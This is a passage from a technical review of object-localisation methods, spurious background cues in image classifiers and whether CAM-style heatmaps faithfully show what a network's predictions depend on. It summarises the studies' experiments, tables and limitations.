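Choe and colleagues gave every method the same images with marked object locations for choosing its settings: 10 per class for ImageNet, about 5 per species for the 200-species bird collection and 25 per class for OpenImages. For each method, dataset and network (VGG, Inception and ResNet-50), they tried 30 random combinations of settings, kept the best one and tested it on separate images.

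The scores below are averages over the three networks. On ImageNet and birds, the score is the share of objects located, averaged over overlap requirements of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, using the best threshold for each method. On OpenImages, which has object outlines, the score measures how well the map ranks object pixels above background pixels.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
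| Ordinary CAM | 62.4 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 61.2 |
| CutMix | 62.2 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 60.9 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 62.6 | 60.6 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| ADL | 61.7 | 61.1 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| SPG | 62.2 | 57.5 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| ACoL | 61.2 | 60.0 | 56.3 | 59.2 |
| Trained directly on the located images | 64.0 | 80.2 | 71.5 | 71.9 |

The first six rows differ little, and their order depends on the measure. None of the five later methods consistently improved on CAM. With the study's original scoring, which required an overlap of 0.5 on ImageNet and birds, Hide-and-Seek averaged 64.0 and CAM 63.8. The extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), scores birds by pixels as well. Under that scoring, CAM averaged 64.5 and the five later methods 60.8 to 64.0.

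The original papers had reported much more progress. On birds, the share of images with both the right name and a correct box had risen from 49.4% to 62.3%. One reason for the discrepancy is the fixed threshold, at which a flatter map gives a larger box. In a photograph of a duck, the ordinary map peaked on the face, while Hide-and-Seek and ACoL spread the score over the body. When each method used its best threshold, the boxes were about equally good.

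Erasing therefore widened the maps, as the fading-gradient explanation predicts, but it did not separate objects from their surroundings any better. Consistent with this, ACoL and ADL located objects better when their thresholds made them erase less, and Hide-and-Seek and ADL did better when they erased less often.

Choe and colleagues recommend Hide-and-Seek and ACoL, two methods meant to widen the maps, as ways to improve classifiers. In their tests, Hide-and-Seek raised classification accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points and ACoL by 2.3, but almost all of that gain came from one of the nine combinations of network and dataset. This was VGG on birds, where ordinary training reached only 50.1%, against 75.9% with Hide-and-Seek and 71.8% with ACoL. In the other eight combinations, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. The team had chosen all the settings for localisation, so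 VGG can probably do far better than 50.1% on birds.

The last row of the table is for a network trained to mark object pixels, using only the located images that the other methods used to choose their settings. It had no separate images for choosing its own settings, which is unrealistic. Choe and colleagues corrected this in the extended version by setting aside a fifth of the located images, and the network still averaged 72.3, compared with 64.5 for CAM. One located image per class was enough to beat CAM on birds and OpenImages, and three were enough on ImageNet. Birds are an easy case because one image for each of 200 species gives 200 examples of the same kind of object. The comparison shows how much information about object location the class labels lack, but not what a classifier relies on, since this network doesn't classify images.

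This conclusion covers methods published up to 2019, plus the newer GC-Net, which the extended version tested on ImageNet. GC-Net predicts a rectangle or an ellipse around the object, and it scored 9.9 points below CAM. The alignment loss of Kim and colleagues later produced much larger gains on birds than any of the five methods achieved here, so other changes in training may well work better than erasing. It is unclear whether those gains would hold under the same search over settings, using the same images with known object locations.

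### Learning to model the whole image

The generative classifiers described at the start have a different training objective. The diffusion model can estimate the noise in a photograph accurately only if it captures the feathers and the ripples as well as the head.

Li and colleagues compared such classifiers with standard ones on four image datasets, each with a harder test. For Waterbirds and CelebA (hair colour), the harder test was the group of images on which a classifier performed worst. For Camelyon (microscope images of tissue), it was images from a new hospital. For FMoW (satellite images), it was images from later years, in the region where a classifier performed worst.

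| Images | Standard, ordinary test | Standard, harder test | Generative, ordinary test | Generative, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |

Three methods designed to counter shortcuts reached only 28.9% to 32.9% accuracy on the worst-performing group in Waterbirds. The methods did not use labels identifying which images had unusual backgrounds.

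The gap of 47 points on Waterbirds overstates the effect of the objective. The researchers trained every classifier from scratch, and ResNet-50 does much better on this dataset when pretrained on ImageNet. In Roder and Schweighofer's experiments, the pretrained version reached 74.9%, close to the generative result. The generative classifier also used an image encoder trained on other data to compress each picture. With a simple encoder fitted only to the Waterbirds images, its worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. That is still far above 32.2%, and on Camelyon the simple encoder did slightly better than the pretrained one.

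Li and colleagues also plotted accuracy on the harder test against accuracy on the ordinary one for many training runs. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative and standard classifiers followed the same trend line, so the generative classifiers' advantage may come from being better classifiers in general. On CelebA, the generative classifiers did better in the worst group than standard classifiers with similar accuracy on the ordinary test, which is stronger evidence that the two kinds use different features.

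Accuracy across groups doesn't show that a model uses the whole object. If every waterbird could be recognised by its beak, a classifier that used only beaks would score 100% in all four groups. The same goes for a generative classifier because, as shown earlier, the probability of the body cancels out during classification if it is equal under both labels.

### The Gaussian analysis

To find out when the generative approach helps, Li and colleagues studied artificial data with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. A core feature equals the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. A shortcut feature has size B, and its sign matches the label's in 90% of examples. Another 1,024 features are pure noise.

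Their standard classifier was logistic regression, which ends up at the maximum-margin solution. Their generative one was linear discriminant analysis, which describes each class by a bell-shaped distribution and gives both classes the same spread. When features vary independently within a class, the weight of each one is

w = (difference between the class averages) / (variance within a class)

With unlimited data, the core feature's weight is 2 / 0.0225, or about 89. The shortcut averages 0.8B in one class and −0.8B in the other, with a variance of 0.36B², so its weight is 1.6B / 0.36B², or about 4.4 / B. Multiplying this weight by the shortcut's strength, B, gives a contribution of about 4.4, compared with 89 for the core feature. B cancels out, so making the shortcut stronger does not make the classifier rely on it more. In the earlier gradient example, a feature's contribution grew with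 the square of its strength.

The experimental results match this calculation. Linear discriminant analysis put almost no weight on the shortcut with as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. The two had similar overall accuracy, but logistic regression did much worse on the examples where the shortcut was wrong.

The generative classifier's advantage depends on a consistent core feature. When the researchers raised that feature's standard deviation to 0.6, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression on both kinds of test. In the formula, this change reduces the core feature's contribution to 5.6, not much more than the shortcut's 4.4, which explains the result. Varying the amount of noise and the size of the shortcut also changed which classifier did better, and the researchers conclude that neither is better in general. A bird whose markings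 look different in every photograph may be closer to the case where the generative classifier does worse.

Classifying this way also takes a lot of computation. For Waterbirds, the researchers drew 100 samples of noise and tested each with both labels, which takes 200 passes through a network with 395 million parameters. ResNet-50 has 26 million parameters and needs one pass. At 100 samples per class, classifying one photograph among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 100,000 passes. Dropping unlikely classes early reduces this number.

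### Swapping the backgrounds automatically

Another option keeps the standard loss and pastes the objects onto random backgrounds, as Xiao and colleagues did, but this needs an outline of every object. Roder and Schweighofer automated the outlining with a method called AutoBackSwap. They divided each of 287 Waterbirds photographs into a 16 by 16 grid, marked which squares contained the bird, and trained a small network to do the same for the rest of the collection. A second network fills the hole each bird leaves in its background. During training, the method resizes, moves and rotates a bird and pastes it onto a random background.

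The most informative test is again the one that removes birds on unusual backgrounds from the training set. Standard training reached only 33.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 92.2% for AutoBackSwap and 79.1% for the next-best method, which needs a precise outline of every bird. Filling the holes with the image's average colour instead of a realistic background lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, so most of the benefit comes from breaking the link between bird and background.

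The quality of the marking mattered more. Marking too many squares did little harm, but marking only those the bird filled completely lowered accuracy sharply, possibly because parts of the bird then remained in the background. The method therefore depends on location labels, which is consistent with Choe and colleagues' argument, though it needs only a few hundred of them.

Roder and Schweighofer also tried a standard classifier with heavy augmentation: CutMix, random colour changes and mixup, which blends two whole images and their labels. Without the unusual birds, worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9%. On Spawrious, which contains generated pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, it fell in all six versions of the test, from 89.1% to 31.6% in one. On Waterbirds, accuracy on ordinary validation images stayed about the same, so the network had not failed to learn. The researchers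 suspect that these augmentations strengthen the reliance on backgrounds. This fits the way CutMix assigns part of a label to a patch of water, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of CutMix from those of the other two augmentations.

### Copying maps from common classes

A classifier may rely on the background more for some classes than for others. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies collections in which a few classes have many photographs and most have few. When nearly all the pictures of a rare class come from similar places, the place predicts the label unusually well. In the paper's example, the map for "speedboat", a rare class, highlighted the sea, while the map for "tench", a common one, highlighted the fish.

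One network was trained on the full CIFAR-100 collection, which has the same number of images in each class, and another on a version in which some classes were rare. Their maps were similar for common classes but much less so for rare ones. For an image from a rare class, the first network's map was closer to the second network's map for the most likely common class than to the second network's map for the correct class.

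For each training image of a rare class, their method combines the maps of the most likely common classes into a target. An extra loss penalises the squared difference between this target and the map for the correct class, with a larger weight for rarer classes. On a version of ImageNet with rare classes, adding it to five existing methods raised overall accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points and accuracy on the rarest classes by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

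This doesn't mean that the classifier uses more of the object. Each map's weight in the target depends on a score that is higher for smooth, concentrated maps. On a 7 by 7 grid, a map spread evenly over a 3 by 3 block of cells scores 0.52, while one spread evenly over a 5 by 5 block scores 0.30. A map of a large bird's head and neck can therefore get more weight than a map of the whole bird. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the score may penalise large objects, and that even training on equally common classes can produce maps of discriminative parts instead of whole objects.

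The improvement also seems to depend on using both criteria. Accuracy with one of the existing methods was 54.7% without any copying. With copying, it rose to 56.0% when the score used both smoothness and concentration, but fell to 54.0% or 53.6% when the score used only one of them.

The researchers proved that their extra loss moves a map steadily towards its target, and so away from the background if the target avoids it. The proof assumes that training can adjust the map directly, whereas real training changes weights that also affect everything else. The better accuracy on rare classes suggests that the predictions changed too, but the study did not mask the sea in the speedboat pictures to test whether the predictions depended on it less.

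### Separating the loss from the data

A diffusion model differs from ResNet-50 in design and size as well as in its objective. Li and colleagues found that larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds, which makes size an unlikely explanation. They tested the objective more cleanly on text, by training networks of the same design and size to recognise toxic online comments and changing only what each one had to predict.

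| What the network learned to predict | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label, given the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The label, and the comment without its label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The comment, given the label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative objective alone raised worst-group accuracy by almost 26 points but lowered average accuracy by nearly 12. A standard classifier of a different design reached 53.3% in the worst group, so part of the 26-point gain is due to a weak baseline.

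The researchers also tracked how strongly individual comments affected the weights. In a standard classifier, the gradient from comments that fitted the shortcut quickly fell almost to zero, while the gradient from the exceptions started high and then declined. In the generative classifier, both gradients stayed at a similar level and rose slightly. This is direct evidence for the fading residual in a real network, although it comes from text rather than photographs.

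A network might learn more complete features without labels, and the middle row of the table is relevant to this idea. Self-supervised training on images uses tasks that need no labels, such as making the features of two crops of the same photograph agree, so no list of classes determines which features are discriminative. But a classifier trained on the resulting features still uses labels, and its loss can still favour a few of those features. In the text experiment, learning to predict comments without their labels made no difference to the worst group. Label-free training does not reliably remove the influence of the background either. In the ImageNet-9 tests described earlier, unsuitable backgrounds reduced the accuracy of transformers such as DINOv2, which learns without labels, more than that of standard convolutional networks. These results concern shortcuts and backgrounds, so they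 do not show whether label-free features help a classifier use more of an object.

The background-swapping results support a different part of the explanation, that the training images help determine which features the loss favours. Most of the reliance on the background disappeared when only the link between birds and backgrounds changed and the loss stayed the same. Erasing changes which features are available but adds no information about where the object ends, which may be why it spread the maps without improving the boxes. Map copying is the least informative about cause, because it adds a target for the map itself and could raise accuracy by limiting how closely the network fits a few rare images.

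None of these experiments compared how much covering the bird's body lowers the correct class's score before and after the change in training. The evidence that training can reduce reliance on the background is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it makes a classifier use more of the object.

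## Whether a map shows what the prediction depends on

A map is faithful if it shows what the network's output depends on. A map can look plausible without being faithful, because a bright spot on a bird's head looks right to anyone who knows birds, whatever the network did. For a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, the class activation map is faithful in one respect. It splits the logit exactly over the cells of the last grid, as shown earlier, so a head cell with three quarters of the map's total supplies three quarters of the logit (leaving aside the constant).

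### Cells and pixels

That guarantee applies only to cells in the last grid, not to pixels in the image. Each cell is computed through many earlier layers, and in ResNet-50 its receptive field is wider than a 224-pixel image. Suppose the head filter in the water-bird example outputs 4 for head markings surrounded by water, but only 1 when leaves surround them. On water, the head cell scores 24, the water cell scores 0 and the logit is 8. If leaves replace the water, the head cell scores 6 and the logit drops to 3.5. More than half of the original logit therefore depends on the water, even though the water is completely dark in the original map.

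The amount of information that travels between cells varies by network. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Karjauv found little sign of information travelling between cells in ResNet-50. Covering the background barely changed the share of object cells assigned the correct class (33.7% before and 33.5% after). Covering the object lowered the share of images with at least one background cell assigned the correct class from 34.5% to 28.7%, a much smaller fall than in the vision transformers mentioned earlier.

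### Following a cue through the layers

A more direct way to study the problem is to follow one cue through the network. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran the same network on two versions of an image, the original and a copy without the cue. In Waterbirds, for example, the copy showed the same bird on the opposite kind of background. At one layer, they overwrote the original's internal states at the cue's location with the states from the copy, and let the rest of the network run as usual. They then calculated

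W = (z_original − z_overwritten) / (z_original − z_removed)

where each z is the logit of the class that the network predicted for the original image. If the logit is 8 with the water, 3 without it and 4 after overwriting, W is 4/5, or 0.8. A value near 1 means that overwriting the states has the same effect as removing the cue from the image. A value near 0 means that it changes almost nothing.

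Wang and Lu repeated this separately at 17 points in ResNet-50 and 13 in the transformer ViT-B/16. They also measured locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that still lies at the cue's location. W and locality both fall with depth, and locality usually falls first. This means that the cue's influence usually spreads out while overwriting its original location can still undo it, but deeper in the network overwriting that location no longer works. Wang and Lu call this last stage lock-in, and define its start as the first of three consecutive points where W is 0.2 or less. The table also includes UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a nearby object usually match the type of car.

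| Images | Network | Locality fell first | Lock-in occurred | Median depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 61% of the way through |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 62% |

A ResNet-50 computes the logit as an average over the cells of its last grid, so W at that grid equals the share of the background's effect that appears in the background cells of the class activation map. If W is still 0.2 there, four fifths of the background's effect appears on the bird.

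The method itself produces some of the transformer result. A standard ViT-B/16 predicts from a separate class token, which Wang and Lu never overwrote. After the last layer, overwriting the image patches can't change the answer, so W has to reach zero by then. The ResNet-50 result is harder to explain. Wang and Lu counted a cell as background if background filled at least a quarter of it. For a typical bird, that would include most of the 49 cells in the last grid. If lock-in lasts until that grid, the few cells not counted as background must carry most of the background's effect, which is possible but surprising.

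Wang and Lu's controls rule out some simpler explanations. Overwriting random areas of the same size did not produce the pattern, and enlarging the overwritten area delayed lock-in without preventing it. They also trained a small module to reconstruct the cue-free states at a chosen layer. At its best, the module gave worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher before lock-in than after it, so lock-in seems to mark a real change in the network.

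The exact depth is less certain. The depths found with two ways of replacing the background had a correlation of 0.79 over 2,312 images, but differed by more than a tenth of the network's depth for about 40% of them. The figures in the table also come from networks trained on planted shortcuts, and only from images in which removing the cue lowered the logit by at least 0.5. Karjauv's figures suggest that a ResNet-50 mixes object and background much less on ordinary photographs.

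### Highlighting regions the network does not use

In some networks, the map is not exact even for cells. Grad-CAM averages each filter's gradients over the cells, which loses nothing if average pooling follows, but a network without average pooling can give each position its own weight. Suppose the body filter in such a network has responses of 0, 0, 4 and 4 in the four cells of the bird example, and the weights for the species in those cells are 0, 0, 2 and 0. The logit is 8, all of it from the bottom left cell. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 0.5 and produces the map 0, 0, 2, 2. The bottom right cell looks as important as the bottom left one, although it adds nothing to the logit.

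Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed HiResCAM, which multiplies each response by the gradient at the same cell before adding up the filters. In the example this gives 0, 0, 8, 0. LayerCAM does almost the same but drops negative gradients. Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM divides the logit exactly among the cells whenever a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps. If that layer comes after average pooling, as in ResNets and DenseNets, HiResCAM gives the same map as CAM. With several layers after the feature maps, none of these methods has such a guarantee.

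The researchers then trained two networks without average pooling on PASCAL VOC and measured how far each Grad-CAM map was from the exact breakdown. In the two networks, the average distance was 2.76 and 2.69 for birds, among the largest of the 20 classes, and 0.71 and 0.63 for sofas. HiResCAM's distance was always zero because it is the exact breakdown in these networks, so the comparison measures only Grad-CAM's error.

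People tended to prefer the Grad-CAM maps, although they were less accurate than the HiResCAM maps. Draelos and Carin showed online workers both maps for 250 combinations of image and class, without saying which was which. For birds, workers judged the Grad-CAM map more focused on the bird in 61% of answers and chose HiResCAM in 26%. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the true outlines of objects. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object must not be used to test faithfulness. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, a faithful map highlights the tracks and so overlaps poorly with the train.

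Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that cannot use the bottom of the image, so part of what a correct map should show is known in advance. They took a version of VGG-16 whose last grid has 14 rows and permanently set to zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows to the next layer. After allowing for receptive fields, this cut off the lowest 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the change.

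The test used 100 images, each spliced from two photographs of the same kind of animal so that part of one animal lay inside the blind strip, and 100 more made with an image generator. The score is the size of the map inside the strip as a percentage of the size of the whole map, where size means the square root of the sum of squared values. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49%.

| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
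|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The right score is zero, since nothing in the strip can affect the prediction. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure each filter's effect directly rather than using gradients, but this hardly helps, because they too apply one weight to a filter's whole feature map. Most of the methods still highlight the strip much less than a flat map would. Eigen-CAM does not, because it shows the main pattern in the feature maps whether or not the network uses it.

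HiResCAM scores perfectly, but its map errs in the other direction by leaving out pixels that the network can use. The map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image because HiResCAM assigns zero to the nine disconnected rows of the grid. Those zeros are correct for the disconnected cells but wrong for many of the pixels they cover, because the receptive fields of the five remaining rows extend far enough down to include more than half of the blank area.

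### Randomising the network

A much simpler test checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and redrew the map after each step. By the end, nothing the network had learned remained, so a map that explained its predictions should have changed completely.

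The guided backpropagation maps for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, hardly changed. This method traces the class score back to the pixels, discarding negative gradients along the way, and was popular for its crisp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those outlines by a Grad-CAM map, also failed the test. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Integrated gradients and the product of gradient and input gave mixed results. The signs of their values were soon scrambled, but the bird remained visible because both methods multiply by the image.

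The study repeated the comparison with networks trained on shuffled labels. The networks had memorised more than 95% of their training examples, although the labels were unrelated to the images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Adebayo and colleagues point out that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

These results depend partly on how researchers compare two maps. Adebayo and colleagues judged Grad-CAM sensitive to the weights overall, but by one measure of structural similarity, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

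*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenges the choice of task in earlier sanity checks. If a photograph contains one object, the object's outline may resemble a good map whatever the network's weights are. The study therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. In one example, where the label depended on a cup of espresso, the trained network's maps covered only the espresso, while the comparison networks' maps also covered the other object. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks too. The study accepts that a map should depend on the network, but argues that this requirement may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

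Grad-CAM supports that argument, because it passed the randomisation test in 2018 but still highlights parts of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network cannot use. The test is a good way to rule out methods for this purpose, but a pass is little evidence that any particular bright spot is correct.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

People often use heatmaps to look for spurious features. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well this works when the user doesn't know what to look for. They planted one of three cues in a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

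The researchers first checked whether each network used the cue. They added it to images of other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. A network counted as reliant if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue. They then compared heatmaps from the two kinds of network in three situations.

- On images with the cue, they checked whether the reliant network's map picked it out. The maps did so for the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blur.
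- On images without the cue, they checked whether the two networks' maps differed enough to raise suspicion. The results were inconclusive for every method.
- On images with the cue, they also checked whether the normal network's map wrongly suggested reliance. This sometimes happened, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the network uses it.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, in most cases with an explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use. When participants did not know about the possible cues, no explanation helped them detect the classifier's reliance on them. Among those who did know, only one method helped, and only for visible cues. It measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the user has named, such as stripes. The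 heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The study did not test CAM or Grad-CAM, so the result applies to them only by analogy.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the cue is unknown. It proposes a common score for comparing different kinds of explanation in that setting.

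In a well-known success, Lapuschkin and colleagues found a copyright tag on horse pictures that they hadn't suspected. The two results are compatible because a map can't highlight a tag in an image that doesn't have one, and this is the situation in which Adebayo and colleagues found the maps least useful. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag, so anyone who looked at enough maps would come across it. The chance of finding an unknown cue depends on which images people inspect as well as on the mapping method. A background blur is harder to find whichever images they inspect, because a map that highlights the background doesn't show that the blur is the reason.

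### Synthesised images can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a synthesised image can be unrelated to how a unit responds to real photographs, even though starting from noise seems to avoid the need to choose a photograph.

Researchers added a small circuit to each unit in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier. The circuit contains a detector that distinguishes natural photographs from images being synthesised to visualise a unit, with 99.49% accuracy. For a photograph, the circuit passes on the unit's normal response, for example to feathers. During synthesis, it passes on the response of a different unit, so the picture might show a doughnut. The researchers could shuffle which picture each unit in the layer produced, or make every unit produce the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

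A second method needs no detector. Image synthesis usually drives a unit's activation far above its maximum on real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues added units that are inactive below that maximum and dominate above it. In one layer of a ResNet-50, the synthesised images for all 512 filters were then nearly identical, and the network's accuracy did not change.

The researchers acknowledge that in an ordinary study, nobody is likely to have tampered with the network, so they also examined unmodified networks. They compared the units activated by a synthesised image with those activated by natural images of the same class, and report that the network processes the two kinds of image largely along different paths. They still consider synthesised images useful for studying networks, but they proved that such images are guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network.

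This makes the arms in the synthesised "dumbbell" pictures, for example, weaker evidence of how the classifier treats real dumbbells. It matters less for the spurious features that Neuhaus and colleagues found, because they also checked those features on real photographs.

### The limits of covering a region

Changing the image and watching the output tests dependence better than looking at a map, and many of the standard scores for heatmaps do this automatically. Eshghi and colleagues list the main ones. Deletion removes the pixels that are brightest in the heatmap first and records how quickly the network's confidence falls. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores those pixels first. Average drop keeps only the highlighted region and measures how much confidence falls.

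All these tests have the same weakness, because the edited image is unlike anything in the training set. A grey square over the bird's head removes the markings, but it also adds four straight edges and a patch of uniform colour, and either change could make the logit fall. The square may even resemble something in another class. Karjauv found that, for some ImageNet classes, covering the object made the background cells of convolutional networks predict the correct class more often, which is hard to explain if the cover only removes evidence. A newer score, ROAD, is meant to correct for the bias that removal introduces.

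A control edit helps to separate these effects. Because of them, Wang and Lu replaced each background with a real one instead of blacking it out or blurring it. They also made sham edits, in which the new background was of the same kind as the old one. Both edits disturb the image in similar ways, but only changing the kind of background removes the cue, so the difference between their effects is a fairer estimate of how much the cue matters.

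Redundant cues cause a different problem. In the earlier cat example, removing either the fur or the outline left the probability of the network's answer fairly high, so neither seemed to matter much. In that case, measuring logits instead of probabilities solves the problem, because removing the fur still lowers the difference between the logits by 3, and removing the outline lowers it by 2.

Logits don't always help, though. Suppose the bird's head and the water each produce a signal of 4, and a unit in the network passes on only the stronger of the two. Covering either one alone doesn't change the logit, because the other still produces a signal of 4. Only covering both lowers it. To detect this, researchers have to test the effect of covering the head both with the water visible and with it covered, which gives effects of 0 and 4. Testing every combination of ten regions would take 1,024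 images, so researchers usually test a few combinations that they have reason to suspect.

The same example shows why the question "what does the prediction depend on?" can have two correct answers. Removing the head does not change the prediction while the water is there, but the head is enough for the prediction if the water is removed.

### Reading three maps of the water bird

Suppose three ResNet-50 networks each name the bird in the running example correctly, but their class activation maps differ. One map highlights only the head, another the water, and the third the whole bird.

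When the map highlights the head, the cells there have the highest scores for the species, and they supply most of its logit unless the scores elsewhere add up to a lot. The body may still contribute substantially, because low scores can add up over many cells that look dark on the map. The high score at the head may also depend on the water around it as well as the head markings.

One could test the head by replacing it with the head of the closest rival species, blending the edges, and measuring the difference between the two species' logits. As a control, the new head would come from another bird of the same species. In the earlier example, the bird's species had a logit of 8 and its rival had 1. If an edit removed the body filter's response and changed nothing else, the logits would fall to 6 and −1. The correct species' logit drops by a quarter, but the difference is still 7, so the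 body plays no part in choosing between these two species. Removing the head filter's response instead gives both species a logit of 2, so the network no longer favours either. Repeating the head swap with leaves in the background would show whether the head's effect depends on the water.

The map shows that cells over the water score highly for this species, but that alone doesn't establish that the network has learned a shortcut. Those cells may give every water bird in the list the same score, in which case the water helps to rule out woodland birds but doesn't help to distinguish this species from other water birds. The cells may also be responding partly to the bird itself, which lies within their receptive field.

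Changing the background behind the bird, as Mucsányi and colleagues suggest for tests of this kind, would largely show whether the prediction depends on the background. The test needs at least two new backgrounds, one of different water and one of woodland.

| Effect of different water | Effect of woodland | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | Large fall | The prediction depends on there being water |
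| Large fall | Equally large fall | The edit itself disturbs the network, or it relied on some detail of the original water |
| Little change | Little change | The network doesn't need the water while the bird is visible |

Here too, if replacing the water with woodland lowers the logits of the species and its closest rival by the same amount, the water has no effect on the choice between them. The last row of the table also doesn't show whether water alone is enough for the network to name the species. Testing that requires photographs of the same kind of water with no bird.

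The map that highlights the whole bird looks the most reassuring but supports the weakest conclusion. It shows that all the cells over the bird have fairly high scores for the species, but those scores may include a component shared by every similar species, and a different way of rescaling the map may have brightened the body. If the map came from Grad-CAM on a network without average pooling, averaging the gradients could also have spread the highlight over parts that the network doesn't use. A difference map against the closest rival species is a sensible first step because it removes the shared component and takes little extra computation. If the body disappears from the difference map, the network probably distinguishes those two species by the head.

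If the body remains, the next step is to swap it for a rival's body while leaving the head and the water unchanged, again with a same-species swap as a control. If the difference between the logits then falls a lot, the network uses the body. If it falls only a little, the network might still be able to identify the bird from its body when the head is missing. Real photographs can help test this without artificial cover, because one in five pictures of this species shows the bird diving or with its head under a wing. If the network still distinguishes the species from its closest rival in those pictures, including on unfamiliar backgrounds, it must be using something on the rest of the bird. If it can't, the plain brown body may look the same in both species, in which case no classifier could do better.
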